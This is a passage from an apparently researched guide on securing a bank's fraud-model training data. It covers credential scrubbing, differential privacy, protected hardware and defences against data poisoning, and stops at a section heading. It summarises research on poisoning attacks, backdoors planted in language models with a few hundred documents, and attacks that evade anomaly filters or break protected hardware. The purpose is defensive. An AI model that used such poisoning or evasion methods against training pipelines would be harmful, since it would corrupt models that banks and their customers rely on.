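Restrictions on access can fail, so the bank should also reduce what a thief would find. In the Cursor case, the read-only restriction worked, but credentials in the data still gave the attacker a way into other systems. A cleaning program should remove secrets before anyone stores or shares the text.

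Such programs usually search for patterns, and some secrets have much clearer patterns than others. Wiz reports that every Nebius storage key begins with "NAKI", which makes these keys easy to find. Keys from Vultr and Lambda Labs are 20 capital letters and digits with no fixed beginning. A filter that deleted every string like this might also delete payment references that investigators need. A password in the middle of a sentence may have no pattern. Wiz also reports that GitHub's automatic search for leaked secrets doesn't detect the storage keys of any of the six services, and that other scanners commonly miss them too.

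A miss rate measured on one collection of text may therefore be a poor guide to the miss rate on the bank's own case notes. The bank could test its cleaner by adding 300 fake credentials to copies of the notes and counting how many remain after cleaning. If the cleaner finds all 300, the bank can be 95% confident that the miss rate for credentials like these is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000, again with none missed. Either result would apply only to the kinds of secret the testers thought of. When the cleaner finds a real credential, the bank should also cancel it, because other copies of the note may exist.

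Identifiers are harder to remove because the model needs some of the information they carry. A fraud model may count the payments made with a card in the past hour, so it must recognise payments from the same card. The bank can replace each card number with a code computed from the number and a secret key. The same card always gets the same code, but nobody without the key can turn the code back into a number.

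Identifying customers by code protects them much better from a casual reader than from someone who already knows something about them. A neighbour who knows that a customer bought a piano at three in the morning could find that row and use its code to find the customer's other payments. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu et al., 2025) describes traditional de-identification as increasingly inadequate because attackers can link records to outside information. If the bank changed the codes every month, the neighbour could find only one month of payments, but the model could no longer detect longer patterns.

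Cleaning also removes the names and telephone numbers that investigators need to ask customers about payments. Investigators can find these in the live case system, so the training copy doesn't need them. But a data scientist who finds the cleaned notes too damaged to be useful may ask a colleague for the originals. A bank that wants people to use the cleaned version has to repair such damage quickly.

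### Retention limits and separate copies for suppliers

If the bank uses a 12-month training window, it can delete the 780,000 older records from the training dataset. That would remove 76% of the records someone could steal from it, without changing what the model trains on next month. The bank may have to keep the payments elsewhere for accounting, but data scientists don't need access to that archive.

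The retention limit can't be too short. True labels can take 180 days to arrive, so a bank that deleted payments after three months would lose many of them before learning whether they were fraudulent. Old records also help when earlier fraud methods return, and engineers may need them to reproduce an old fault. Staff who expect to need deleted data often save a private copy first, which is worse than keeping the data officially for longer. A small, sealed archive, with a named person who approves access, would give them less reason to keep private copies.

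The bank should give each supplier its own copy of the data instead of access to the shared dataset. The copy contains only the columns and records needed for that job, and the bank deletes it when the job ends. The bank can also generate each supplier's card codes with a different secret key, so that a thief who steals copies from two suppliers can't match customers by their codes.

Separate copies also make it easier to respond to a breach. The bank can delete or block one supplier's copy without interrupting the others, and it knows exactly what data that supplier had. But separate copies take extra work whenever records change. Each correction or erasure has to reach every copy, so a bank with eight suppliers has to update eight copies and could miss one. Engineers sometimes avoid this work by giving all the suppliers one copy with every column that any of them needs, which removes most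 of the benefit.

### Debugging without seeing the records

An engineer can sometimes find a fault without opening a real record. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019) lists six jobs for which people usually inspect data, including checking that it looks sensible, examining mistakes and finding out why a model performs badly for some users. The paper's method trains a generative model on the data under differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the result. The engineer then looks only at artificial examples this model produces, not at the real records.

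The researchers tested the idea on two faults they planted in simulations. In both, the data stayed on users' phones, as in federated learning, where phones train a shared model and send back changes to its parameters instead of records.

In a keyboard app that predicts the next word, a fault joined the first two words in 10% of sentences, so the app treated each pair as one unknown word. Ordinary monitoring would have shown only that unknown words had become more frequent, so the researchers trained a generative model on the unknown words alone. Before the fault, its ten most probable words were programming terms such as "regex" and "xcode". Afterwards, seven of the ten were pairs such as "i have" and "you can", which made the cause fairly obvious. The data came from 342,477 users of a programming website. The training had an epsilon of 9.22, where a smaller epsilon means stronger protection.

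The other fault was in a banking app that reads handwriting on cheques. An update inverted the brightness of the images on half the phones. Users had to correct the app more often, but no one could tell why from their corrections. The researchers trained one image generator on data from users for whom the app worked well and another on data from users for whom it worked badly. The generated images were crude, but the inversion was obvious when the researchers compared the two sets.

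The privacy result for the cheque experiment was a projection. The simulation had only 3,400 users and an epsilon of about 10 million, which offers no meaningful protection. Augenstein and colleagues calculated that an app with two million users could get pictures of the same quality with an epsilon between 1.48 and 2.38. *GS-WGAN* (2020) later addressed the same debugging task with an epsilon of 599, which is much better than the simulation's but still offers very weak protection.

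Both planted faults affected many records, and the researchers acknowledge that rarer faults need further work. They also acknowledge that repeated attempts to tune a generator use up the privacy guarantee. The bank's currency fault affected 700 payments out of more than a million, so a generator trained on all the payments would probably hide it. Training only on foreign payments would make the fault much easier to see. But that group has far fewer customers, so hiding any one of them would take more random noise.

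Ponomareva and colleagues report that the dominant methods for tabular data such as the bank's select certain statistics, measure them with added noise, and generate records that fit the results. Maintainers could find the currency fault in those records only if someone had chosen to measure amounts by currency.

Artificial data can still expose real records, because a generative model can memorise a record and reproduce it almost exactly. For this reason, Ponomareva and colleagues call the belief that artificial data is automatically private a dangerous misconception. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) also warns that methods without a formal guarantee can give a false sense of privacy. The safest artificial records are invented without using customer data. For example, an engineer who suspects a fault in the currency script could make up twenty payments in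 yen and dollars, run them through the script and look for wrong amounts.

Newer work at Google often gives developers statistics about many users instead of artificial records. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) applied this approach to a problem much like the keyboard experiment in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system in which language models analyse unstructured data inside protected hardware and differential privacy limits what the combined results reveal. Outsiders can check some of its privacy properties without the company's cooperation. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) write in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* that such results can help developers understand how people use AI features and where the features fail.

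These systems address familiar maintenance questions. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* lists whether a model is drifting, whether it has hidden biases and how often it is wrong in real use. Google uses such private statistics in its Recorder app and its Gboard keyboard. At the bank, each day's average payment in each currency would probably reveal the faulty script at once, since an amount in yen misread as euros looks more than a hundred times too large.

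Working from statistics instead of real rows is slower when the engineer doesn't know what to look for. Someone browsing real payments may notice an oddity by accident, but a statistic shows only what it was chosen to measure. Engineers who get stuck will still ask for real rows, and it is better to grant them limited access, such as 50 rows for a day, than to make no provision for these requests.

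### Training inside protected hardware

A bank that rents machines for training also has to trust the company that runs them. The bank can encrypt the data in storage and in transit, but the training program normally has to decrypt it in memory, where an administrator of the machine could read it. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor designed to prevent this by keeping its memory encrypted with keys that the machine's operating system and administrators don't have.

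Before sending any data, the bank asks the hardware for an attestation, which is a signed measurement of the software running in the protected area. If the measurement matches the training software the bank approved, the bank sends the key to its dataset. The data is then readable only inside the protected processors, which encrypt everything they send to each other. According to *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the protection is meant to hold even if an attacker controls all the software on the host machine. Google writes that administrators can't enter the protected workloads in Private AI Compute, its own service of this kind.

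The hardware hides the data from the operator, but the bank's own training software can read it. If that software contains code that hides records in the model's parameters, the attestation will confirm that the malicious version is running. The finished model can still leak its training data, and a thief with a stolen key can still copy a dataset from ordinary storage.

Measurements of the slowdown vary greatly. The work runs on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation when large models are trained. The last column applies each result to a training run that normally takes six hours.

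| Measurement | Reported cost | Six-hour run would take |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, four GPUs, average | 8.68 times as long | 52 hours |
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-2-XL, four GPUs, default settings | 41.6 times as long | 250 hours |
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-2-XL, four GPUs, after tuning | 3.03 times as long | 18 hours |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight GPUs | 10–13% | About 7 hours |

The last row comes from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Both studies attribute the slowdown mainly to communication. GPUs that train a model together constantly exchange results. The sender has to encrypt each message, and the receiver has to decrypt and check it. Many small messages add far more delay than a few large ones, so Lee and colleagues reduced the delay considerably by combining messages.

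The studies used different models and software, so the gap doesn't measure how much the hardware has improved. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business that would benefit from a low figure, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine, which is a sound design. A fraud model that fits on one GPU would avoid communication between GPUs, so the bank's overhead might be lower than any in the table.

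Asad and Grunseid also found that protection adds only about 1–3% overhead when a well-configured system runs a finished language model, compared with 30–40% under standard software settings. A team that tries protected hardware without adjusting its software might therefore reject it because of avoidable overhead.

The protected mode also makes debugging harder, which these percentages don't measure. It disables detailed profiling and precise timing on the GPU because both could reveal what is in protected memory, so an engineer loses the usual tools for finding out why a run has become slow. Repeating the run on an unprotected machine with the same data gets around this, but it gives up the protection when people are examining the system most closely. If the problem is only speed, invented records of the same size and format will often work just as well.

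Researchers also showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat the protection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two such attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which attackers extracted secrets using a device placed between the memory and the rest of the computer. Both worked because the processor encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time. Manufacturers can fix this only by changing the hardware. The attacker has to install the device by hand, so machines in a closely guarded data centre are safer than those in a small supplier's office.

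An attacker may also extract the keys behind attestation, and then a bank can no longer be sure that a machine is what it appears to be. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports an attack that used only software, without physical access, to extract a root secret from AMD's Milan generation of server processors. Before relying on protected hardware, the bank should therefore ask a supplier which processors it uses as well as who can enter the building.

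## Limiting what each update reveals with differential privacy

Restricting access protects the stored records, but the bank still has to release a model that learned from them. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one record from that model, even someone who holds the parameters or has kept every earlier version. For this protection, the bank must add random noise during training, which usually makes the model less accurate. The protection also weakens each time the bank retrains on the same record.

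### The definition and what it rules out

Let A be a training procedure that involves some randomness. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

For example, suppose S is the set of models that give the 3 a.m. piano payment at least a 70% chance of being genuine, and training without that payment produces such a model 10% of the time. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, training with the payment can produce one at most 11.1% of the time. δ allows for rare outcomes that break this limit, so owners set it very low.

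The definition also limits membership inference. An attacker's test flags a record when the model falls into some set S, so the same inequality applies to the test's results:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a test with a 0.1% false-positive rate can find at most about 0.27% of members. Among the 101,000 candidate payments used earlier, that means fewer than three true hits and about 100 false ones. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) shows that the definition is equivalent to limits of this kind on every possible test. The guarantee therefore covers attacks not yet invented, and it holds even if the attacker has a stolen copy of all the other records.

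The limit loosens quickly as ε grows. At the same false-positive rate, an attack can find at most 0.74% of members when ε is 2, about 15% when it is 5, and 99.9% when it is 7.

### Training with clipped gradients and noise

The standard method, DP-SGD, changes how each training step uses the gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each parameter. The program draws a random batch of records and computes a separate gradient for each. It clips any gradient longer than a chosen limit C, shrinking it to length C without changing its direction. It sums the clipped gradients, adds random noise and divides by the batch size. Finally, it moves the parameters a small distance in the direction opposite the result, as in ordinary training.

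Suppose C is 1 and the piano payment's gradient is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the program shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). A supermarket payment with gradient (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is, because its length is only 0.5. The program then adds noise with a standard deviation of σC to each entry of the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier. If σ is 1, the noise is typically larger than the piano payment's contribution. But if 500 payments in the batch each add 0.3 to the first entry, the noise barely affects their total of 150, so the model can still learn what many records share.

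The total ε for a training run depends on the noise multiplier, the number of steps and how often each record enters a batch. Querying the model or inspecting its parameters after training does not weaken the guarantee, because neither uses the records again.

DP-SGD also takes more computation than ordinary training because it has to compute and clip each example's gradient, while ordinary training needs only the sum. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that this takes much more memory and time for large models.

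### How losses add up over updates

If the bank trains on the same record in k updates, each with a privacy loss of at most ε, someone who sees all the resulting models can combine what they reveal. The simplest safe estimate of the total loss is the sum, kε, which is 36.5 for 365 daily updates at ε = 0.1.

A more careful calculation, known as advanced composition, gives a lower total in exchange for a small extra failure probability δ′:

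kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ′))

With δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the two terms are about 3.8 and 9.2. Their total, 13.0, is much lower than 36.5 but still far too high to rule out a successful membership test. For 12 monthly updates, the formula gives 1.8 and simple addition gives 1.2. Both are valid upper limits, so the bank can use the lower one. Kairouz and colleagues also worked out the exact worst-case limit, which is tighter than either but harder to calculate.

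Frequent releases can also require more noise. *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (2026) describes two problems for which earlier researchers proved that publishing an answer at each of T steps, instead of once, increases the unavoidable error by a factor of roughly T^(1/3). For 365 daily answers, the factor is about seven.

If the bank uses each record in only one update, the privacy loss for that record stays at 0.1 however many updates follow. July's training may start from June's model, but it doesn't use June's records again, so it can't reveal more about them than June's model already did. The limit holds even against someone who compares the two models.

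When the bank retrains to honor a customer's erasure request, it adds to the other customers' privacy loss because the new run uses their records again. The run adds nothing to the loss of the customer whose record was removed. If 100 erasure requests a year each led to full retraining at ε = 0.1, the other customers' total loss would rise by 10 under simple addition. Combining the requests into one run each month would avoid most of this increase.

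### Full retraining or new data only

This is a reason to train only on new data, but the smaller batch has fewer records to outweigh the noise.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the bank caps payments at €1,000 and publishes their average using the Laplace mechanism, a standard way of adding noise. With n payments, the noise has an average size of €1,000/(nε). The table compares three ways of choosing the data for each monthly average.

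| Data used each month | Payments | ε per update | Average noise | Total ε for one record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New batch only | 20,000 | 1.2 | 4 cents | 1.2 |
| Last 12 months | 240,000 | 0.1 | 4 cents | 1.2 |
| Whole dataset | 1,020,000 at first | 0.1 | 1 cent | 1.2 after a year, and still rising |

The first two options add the same noise for the same total privacy loss, because the 12-month window has twelve times as many payments but uses each one twelve times. The choice between them therefore depends on other things, such as how quickly fraud changes and how much poisoned data the new batch might contain. The third option adds the least noise, but its total privacy loss has no upper limit unless the bank eventually stops using old records.

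These figures rely on simple addition. Tighter accounting would favour the window somewhat, especially with more frequent updates.

Late labels make it hard to use a record only once. If the bank trains on a July payment labelled "genuine" and learns in December that it was fraud, it has to use that payment again to correct the model. The bank could wait for reliable labels before using any payment, but then the model would learn about new kinds of fraud months late. It could also reserve part of each record's privacy allowance for one later correction.

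### What private training did to snapshot attacks

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested DP-SGD against their own snapshot attack. They trained small language models on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, with and without 50 added copies of a phrase of rare words.

| Training | Correct next-word predictions | Differential score of the planted phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 23% | 3.94 |
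| Private, ε = 111 | 13.34% | 0.0021 |
| Private, ε = 5 | 11.89% | 0.00045 |

The attack no longer found the phrase, even at ε = 111, which guarantees practically no privacy. But the private models performed so poorly that they mostly predicted the most common word of each type, such as "is" where a verb belonged. A model that has learned so little would be unlikely to reveal a rare phrase anyway, so the experiment doesn't show that a useful model would have resisted the attack.

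The researchers also point out that if an owner hid everything in an update, not just each record separately, the new model could hardly differ from the old one, and so could hardly be better. Differential privacy can hide one customer's payment in July's batch, but it can't hide July's new kind of fraud from someone who compares the versions, because the bank retrained the model to learn it.

### Google's language and keyboard models

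Private training has improved considerably since that experiment. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee has an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google used about 518,000 sequences in each training step to keep the noise relatively small.

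The researchers ran the usual extraction test on about a million training passages and detected no exact or approximate memorisation. All the earlier Gemma models, which Google had trained without differential privacy, showed some memorisation.

The loss of ability was large. VaultGemma correctly answered 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On a set of easy science questions, VaultGemma scored 51.8% and Gemma 3 scored 71.3%. The researchers judged VaultGemma about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

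Keyboard models have a simpler task and a huge number of users, so differential privacy reduces their accuracy less. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that Google had launched more than 30 private models for its Gboard keyboard, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. These guarantees protect everything one user contributes to a model, which is stronger than protecting a single sentence. In tests with users, the models did better than older non-neural models or about as well as earlier language models without differential privacy.

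The lowest figure came from limiting how often each phone took part. For the Portuguese model in Brazil, more than 12,000 phones contributed to each of 2,000 training rounds, but no phone could contribute more than twice. A bank with a few hundred thousand customers would need each of them to contribute far more often to train on that scale.

In 2026, Google changed how it schedules these contributions. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that phones now encrypt their training examples and upload them once, and protected hardware on Google's servers does the training. Previously, the system had to use whichever phones were charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so some contributed much more often than others. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, one phone could contribute up to eight times under the old system. The new system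 reduced that to three, spaced far apart, and needed only about half as much noise for the same privacy budget.

Google tested an English model from the new system on groups of 3.5 million phones. The model took three weeks to train, compared with two months for the previous one, and users typed just as fast and corrected about as many words. Daly and colleagues report that its privacy budget, in a measure called zCDP, was 0.215, down from 0.641. A standard conversion with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ gives an ε of at most about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the previous one, so cutting the budget by about two-thirds lowers the bound on ε by less than half. The previous model was also private, so the test doesn't measure how much privacy reduces accuracy overall.

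The change also introduces a new risk. Raw examples used to stay on the phone, but the new system stores encrypted copies on a server and depends on hardware whose protections researchers have sometimes broken. However, outsiders can now inspect the programs that the system allows to process the data.

Restarting after a crash can also weaken privacy. If a program publishes a model every ten rounds and fails during round 206, the new system lets it restart only from a state saved after one of rounds 200 to 205. Going back further would make it publish the round 200 model again with fresh noise, and two noisy versions reveal more about the training data than one does. An engineer who reruns a failed training job and keeps both models has the same problem.

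### A limit on poisoning

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change a model, even if that record is poisoned. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) use this property to bound what an attacker can achieve by changing k records. When δ is zero, these changes can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε).

Suppose training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a model that accepts stolen cards at a certain shop. With ε = 0.1, ten poisoned records can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. With 47 records, the limit passes 100% and no longer rules anything out. With ε = 1, that happens with only five records, far fewer than the 20 false labels a month that the corrupt contractor could slip in.

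The limit applies even if the attacker has the entire training dataset and knows exactly how the bank trains, as long as the random noise stays secret. It therefore still holds after the data leaks, unlike a defence that relies on keeping the data secret. The limit is weaker with a nonzero δ, because enough poisoned records could make the attack certain to succeed.

In the ferry example, 12 fraudulent payments added to 100 honest ones let a €150 payment pass. If the bank caps these payments at €140 and adds Laplace noise for ε = 0.1, the noise has an average size of €14. With this noise, the fraudster would succeed about 52% of the time instead of always. But a €150 payment would also pass about 24% of the time without any poison, because the noise alone can raise the average enough. A guarantee this strong would make the limit on ferry payments almost useless.

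Ma and colleagues found experimentally that attackers who controlled enough records could manipulate private models, but did less damage than the theory allowed. The real protection may be stronger than the formula guarantees, or the researchers may have missed stronger attacks. Either way, the e^(kε) bound is no help against an attacker with 250 poisoned documents, which was enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models.

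### Large values of ε

Critics object that companies advertise differential privacy with values of ε that guarantee very little. The highest value among the Gboard models is 13.69, at which one user's data could in principle make some outcome about 880,000 times as likely. Xu and Zhang consider a guarantee reasonable at ε = 10 and strong at ε = 1, but even at 10 the factor is about 22,000.

They reply that the formula describes the worst case, and that attacks on private models suggest these models leak less than the formula allows. The snapshot experiment at ε = 111 is consistent with this, although its models were barely useful. The reply is reasonable, but it gives up much of the appeal of differential privacy, since a small ε limits what any attack can reveal, including attacks nobody has tried. An owner who uses a large ε has to rely on tests of known attacks.

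### People who appear in many records

The guarantee protects one unit of data, but a person may appear in many units. For a group of k units, ε becomes kε. If the bank protected single payments at ε = 0.1, the limit for a customer with 50 payments in the dataset would be ε = 5. VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and its guarantee applies to each copy separately. For a passage that appeared seven times, the limit would be 14 instead of 2.

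The bank can protect whole customers instead, as Google protects whole users. It would clip each customer's combined contribution and limit how many of their payments it uses. The limit discards some of the most active customers' payments, and protecting whole customers usually requires more noise than protecting single payments at the same ε. It also doesn't fully protect customers when the training data includes text, because a customer's name may appear in case notes about other people.

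A supplier's ε is therefore of little use without its δ, the unit it protects and the number of updates it covers. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues), published by NIST in March 2025, gives guidance on assessing suppliers' claims.

### Harm to rare cases

Clipping and noise hide unusual records whether or not the owner needs the model to learn from them. If a new kind of fraud accounts for 20 of the month's 20,000 payments, a batch of 1,000 will contain about one example. With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise would probably hide that example's effect on the update.

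Language models have a similar problem with rare facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) taught made-up facts to GPT-2, a small language model, over 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times in each pass for the model to learn it. At ε = 13 or lower, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total. These thresholds are rough because the researchers used only five facts at each frequency.

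Private models may also invent details to fill gaps in what they learned. When the researchers asked VaultGemma to write articles on scientific topics, an automatic check found support for 39.5% of its statements, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. If a bank uses a language model to draft case notes, an invented detail about a customer could be worse than a missing one.

Fine-tuning did less damage. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on new encyclopedia articles, including some about recent AI products. Of the model's statements about those products, 32.9% were supported before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 31.6% after private fine-tuning at ε = 8. Private fine-tuning at that level therefore added no measurable knowledge of the products, but it didn't noticeably harm the model's existing knowledge.

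This supports the common compromise of training first on public text and applying differential privacy only to private data, as Google also does for Gboard. Sinha and colleagues warn that this approach can create a false sense of security, because the public text may contain personal information that the guarantee doesn't cover. The compromise is also less useful for a fraud model, since there is little public data on fraud. The bank might need to handle a new fraud method with a hand-written rule until it has collected enough examples.

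### Whether the parameters need protecting

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* raises a different objection, that a model's owner may be giving up accuracy to stop an attack that users can't carry out. DP-SGD protects against someone who holds the parameters, but users of a deployed model usually see only its outputs.

This argument is good for outside users but weaker for the maintainers who hold the parameters. If the bank trusts the maintainers and restricts their access well, it could reasonably accept a larger ε for its internal fraud model than for a model it installs on customers' phones.

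## Checking, releasing and reversing updates

Differential privacy limits how much a few poisoned records can change a model, but not once an attacker has a few dozen. The bank therefore has to check each update before customers depend on it and be able to undo one that turns out to be bad. Suppose it is preparing its July update from the last 12 months of payments, with 220,000 records it has used before and 20,000 new ones.

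Two documents from 2025 cover most of the checks. In joint guidance published in May, the NSA and its partners ask owners to clean the training data before every run that changes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) came out in April as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and became the European standard EN 304 223 in December. It separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"), and it requires developers to repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. It only recommends treating a major update "as though a new version of a model has been developed" and being able to restore a known good state. The requirements include writing and testing a recovery plan, but the plan doesn't need to include an older model.

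### Checking that the data is what the bank approved

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. When the bank approved its dataset in June, it stored the hash. Before the July run, the training program calculates the hash of those records again, and if an intruder has changed even one old label, the two codes will differ. This works only if the intruder can't also replace the stored hash, so the bank has to keep it where nobody who can write to the data can change it.

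A digital signature connects a hash to whoever approved the file. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the company that sells merchant ratings signs each month's file, the bank can tell whether someone altered it on the way. The NSA and its partners recommend that owners sign the original data and that anyone who revises it sign the revision. They also advise storing each correction as a new entry. To repair 700 currency values, the engineer adds 700 new rows with a signature and a reason, and leaves the old rows in the database. Each training run should start by verifying the database's certificate. If that check fails, the agencies tell owners to abort the training and audit the whole database.

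Poisoned data can pass all of these checks. Suppose a fraudster uses a stolen card at a shop they own, and the cardholder never notices. The payment system signs a record that is accurate except for its label, "genuine". The signature is valid and the hash will match every month, but the model will learn from the false label. A corrupt investigator can also sign false labels with a valid key, and anyone who steals a key can use it to sign whatever they like.

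Hashes also protect the old records much better than the new ones, because the bank has no approved version of the 20,000 July payments to check against. An outsider's poisoned records would arrive among those payments.

Records of who supplied and changed the data are probably most useful after something goes wrong. ETSI warns that "discovery of poisoned data is likely to occur after training (if at all)". Developers who train on public data must therefore document where they got it, and should also record the address and time of collection so that they can check whether their dataset contains data poisoned in a reported attack. At the bank, the same kind of record would show which labels came from a contractor later found to be dishonest.

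### Screening the new records

The bank also has to examine the new payments themselves. The NSA and its partners recommend anomaly detection, which flags records that differ statistically from the rest, but they give no figures for how many poisoned records it catches or how many legitimate ones it flags.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) looks for backdoor triggers in pictures by blending each picture with several others. If the classifier gives every blend the same label, a trigger is probably controlling it. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean pictures, the method missed fewer than 1% of those with triggers. But it only works on a model that has already learned the backdoor, and it isn't obvious how to blend records such as card payments.

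Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, most flagged records can also be honest. If the July batch contains 20 poisoned records, a screen that finds all of them will also flag about 200 honest payments, so only one flagged record in eleven is poisoned. At 100 alerts a day, investigators would need more than two days to check all the flagged records.

Attackers who know about a data filter can design records that pass it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang did this against several common anomaly detectors. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%. The same detectors had stopped older attacks that weren't designed to evade them, so a detection rate measured on old attacks poorly predicts the rate on new ones.

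Screening is even harder with fraud data. The fraudster who raised the limit on ferry payments used only amounts the bank already accepted, so screening for unusual amounts could miss them. The first examples of a new kind of fraud are bound to look unusual, and a filter that deleted all unusual records would remove those most useful for training the model. Holding flagged records back until someone has looked at them is safer than deleting them.

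The speed of a change in a fraud model's performance is not a reliable sign of its cause, although the NSA and its partners suggest that slow changes usually mean drift and abrupt ones point to an attack. Criminals can change their methods overnight, which causes abrupt drift, and a contractor who falsifies 20 labels a month causes a slow change. The guidance also proposes adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data, but in later experiments by Souly and colleagues this did little against simple backdoors in language models.

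### Splitting the dataset among many submodels

Some poison will get past any screen, so the bank could also train in a way that limits the damage. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into separate parts, train one submodel on each, and have the submodels vote on every answer. A record's own content determines which part it goes to, so an added record reaches only one submodel and can change only that submodel's vote.

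Each changed vote takes one from the winner and may give it to the runner-up, so k poisoned records can reduce the winner's lead by at most 2k. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, write the condition for a safe answer as

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

where V₁ and V₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up. Suppose 100 submodels vote 70 to 30 that a payment is fraud. The lead is 40, so k can be as high as 19. Nineteen poisoned records could at worst turn the vote into 51 to 49, and the answer would still be "fraud". With 20, the vote could be tied. The guarantee holds even if the attacker has the whole dataset and knows exactly how the bank trains.

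The limit of 19 applies to records that someone adds or deletes. An altered record can count twice, because the new version may go to a different part from the old one, so the same vote is safe against only nine alterations. The limit covers all the poison in the training data, whenever it arrived. A contractor who falsifies 20 labels a month will have falsified 240 in a 12-month window, far more than a lead of 40 votes can protect against.

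Accuracy falls because each submodel learns from so little data. The table gives results from Levine and Feizi. The last column shows the largest number of changes after which at least half of the test pictures would still be classified correctly.

| Pictures and type of attack | Submodels | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, records added or deleted | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
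| Handwritten digits, records added or deleted | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, records added or deleted | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, records added or deleted | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, records added or deleted | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |
| CIFAR-10, labels changed | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, labels changed | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

On CIFAR-10, adding submodels eventually reduced accuracy and protection, because weak submodels disagree and the winning label's lead shrinks. The results in the last two rows are much better because all the submodels first learned from the whole collection of pictures without labels, and then each used the labels in its own part. This method protects against a corrupt investigator, who changes labels, but not against a fraudster who adds payments.

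With 100 submodels, the bank would train each on 2,400 payments. If 0.5% of payments are fraudulent, each submodel would see only about 12 examples of fraud. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) presents a method that gets stronger guarantees from notably few submodels, which would leave more examples for each. It examines how each submodel would respond to changed labels, rather than assuming that one bad label always flips a vote. Guarantees are weaker for models that learn from networks, such as which cards have paid which merchants. According to *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), when an attacker can poison both labels and links, such data is often too sparse to divide into more than about ten parts, which left almost no guarantee against even one change.

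Dividing the training data among submodels also helps maintainers, who have to retrain only one submodel when they add or delete a record. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured the saving on 1.28 million small pictures. A single model took 5.3 hours to train. One of 16 submodels, built from a narrower network, took 0.2 hours, and all 16 took 2.9 hours. The submodels were slower to answer, at about 2.4 milliseconds a picture compared with 0.3 for the single model, but a card payment could probably tolerate that delay.

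For language models, the delay can be much longer. Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 submodels on 100 examples each to choose which software tool an AI agent should use. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to cause a wrong choice. Each answer took 150 seconds on one GPU, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, but running the submodels in parallel could remove the delay. In another experiment, they poisoned 10% of a preference dataset, far more than any guarantee from 20 submodels could cover. Even so, the success rate of the most successful attack fell from 49% on a single model to 6% on the group of 20.

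### Testing on data the maintainers can't see

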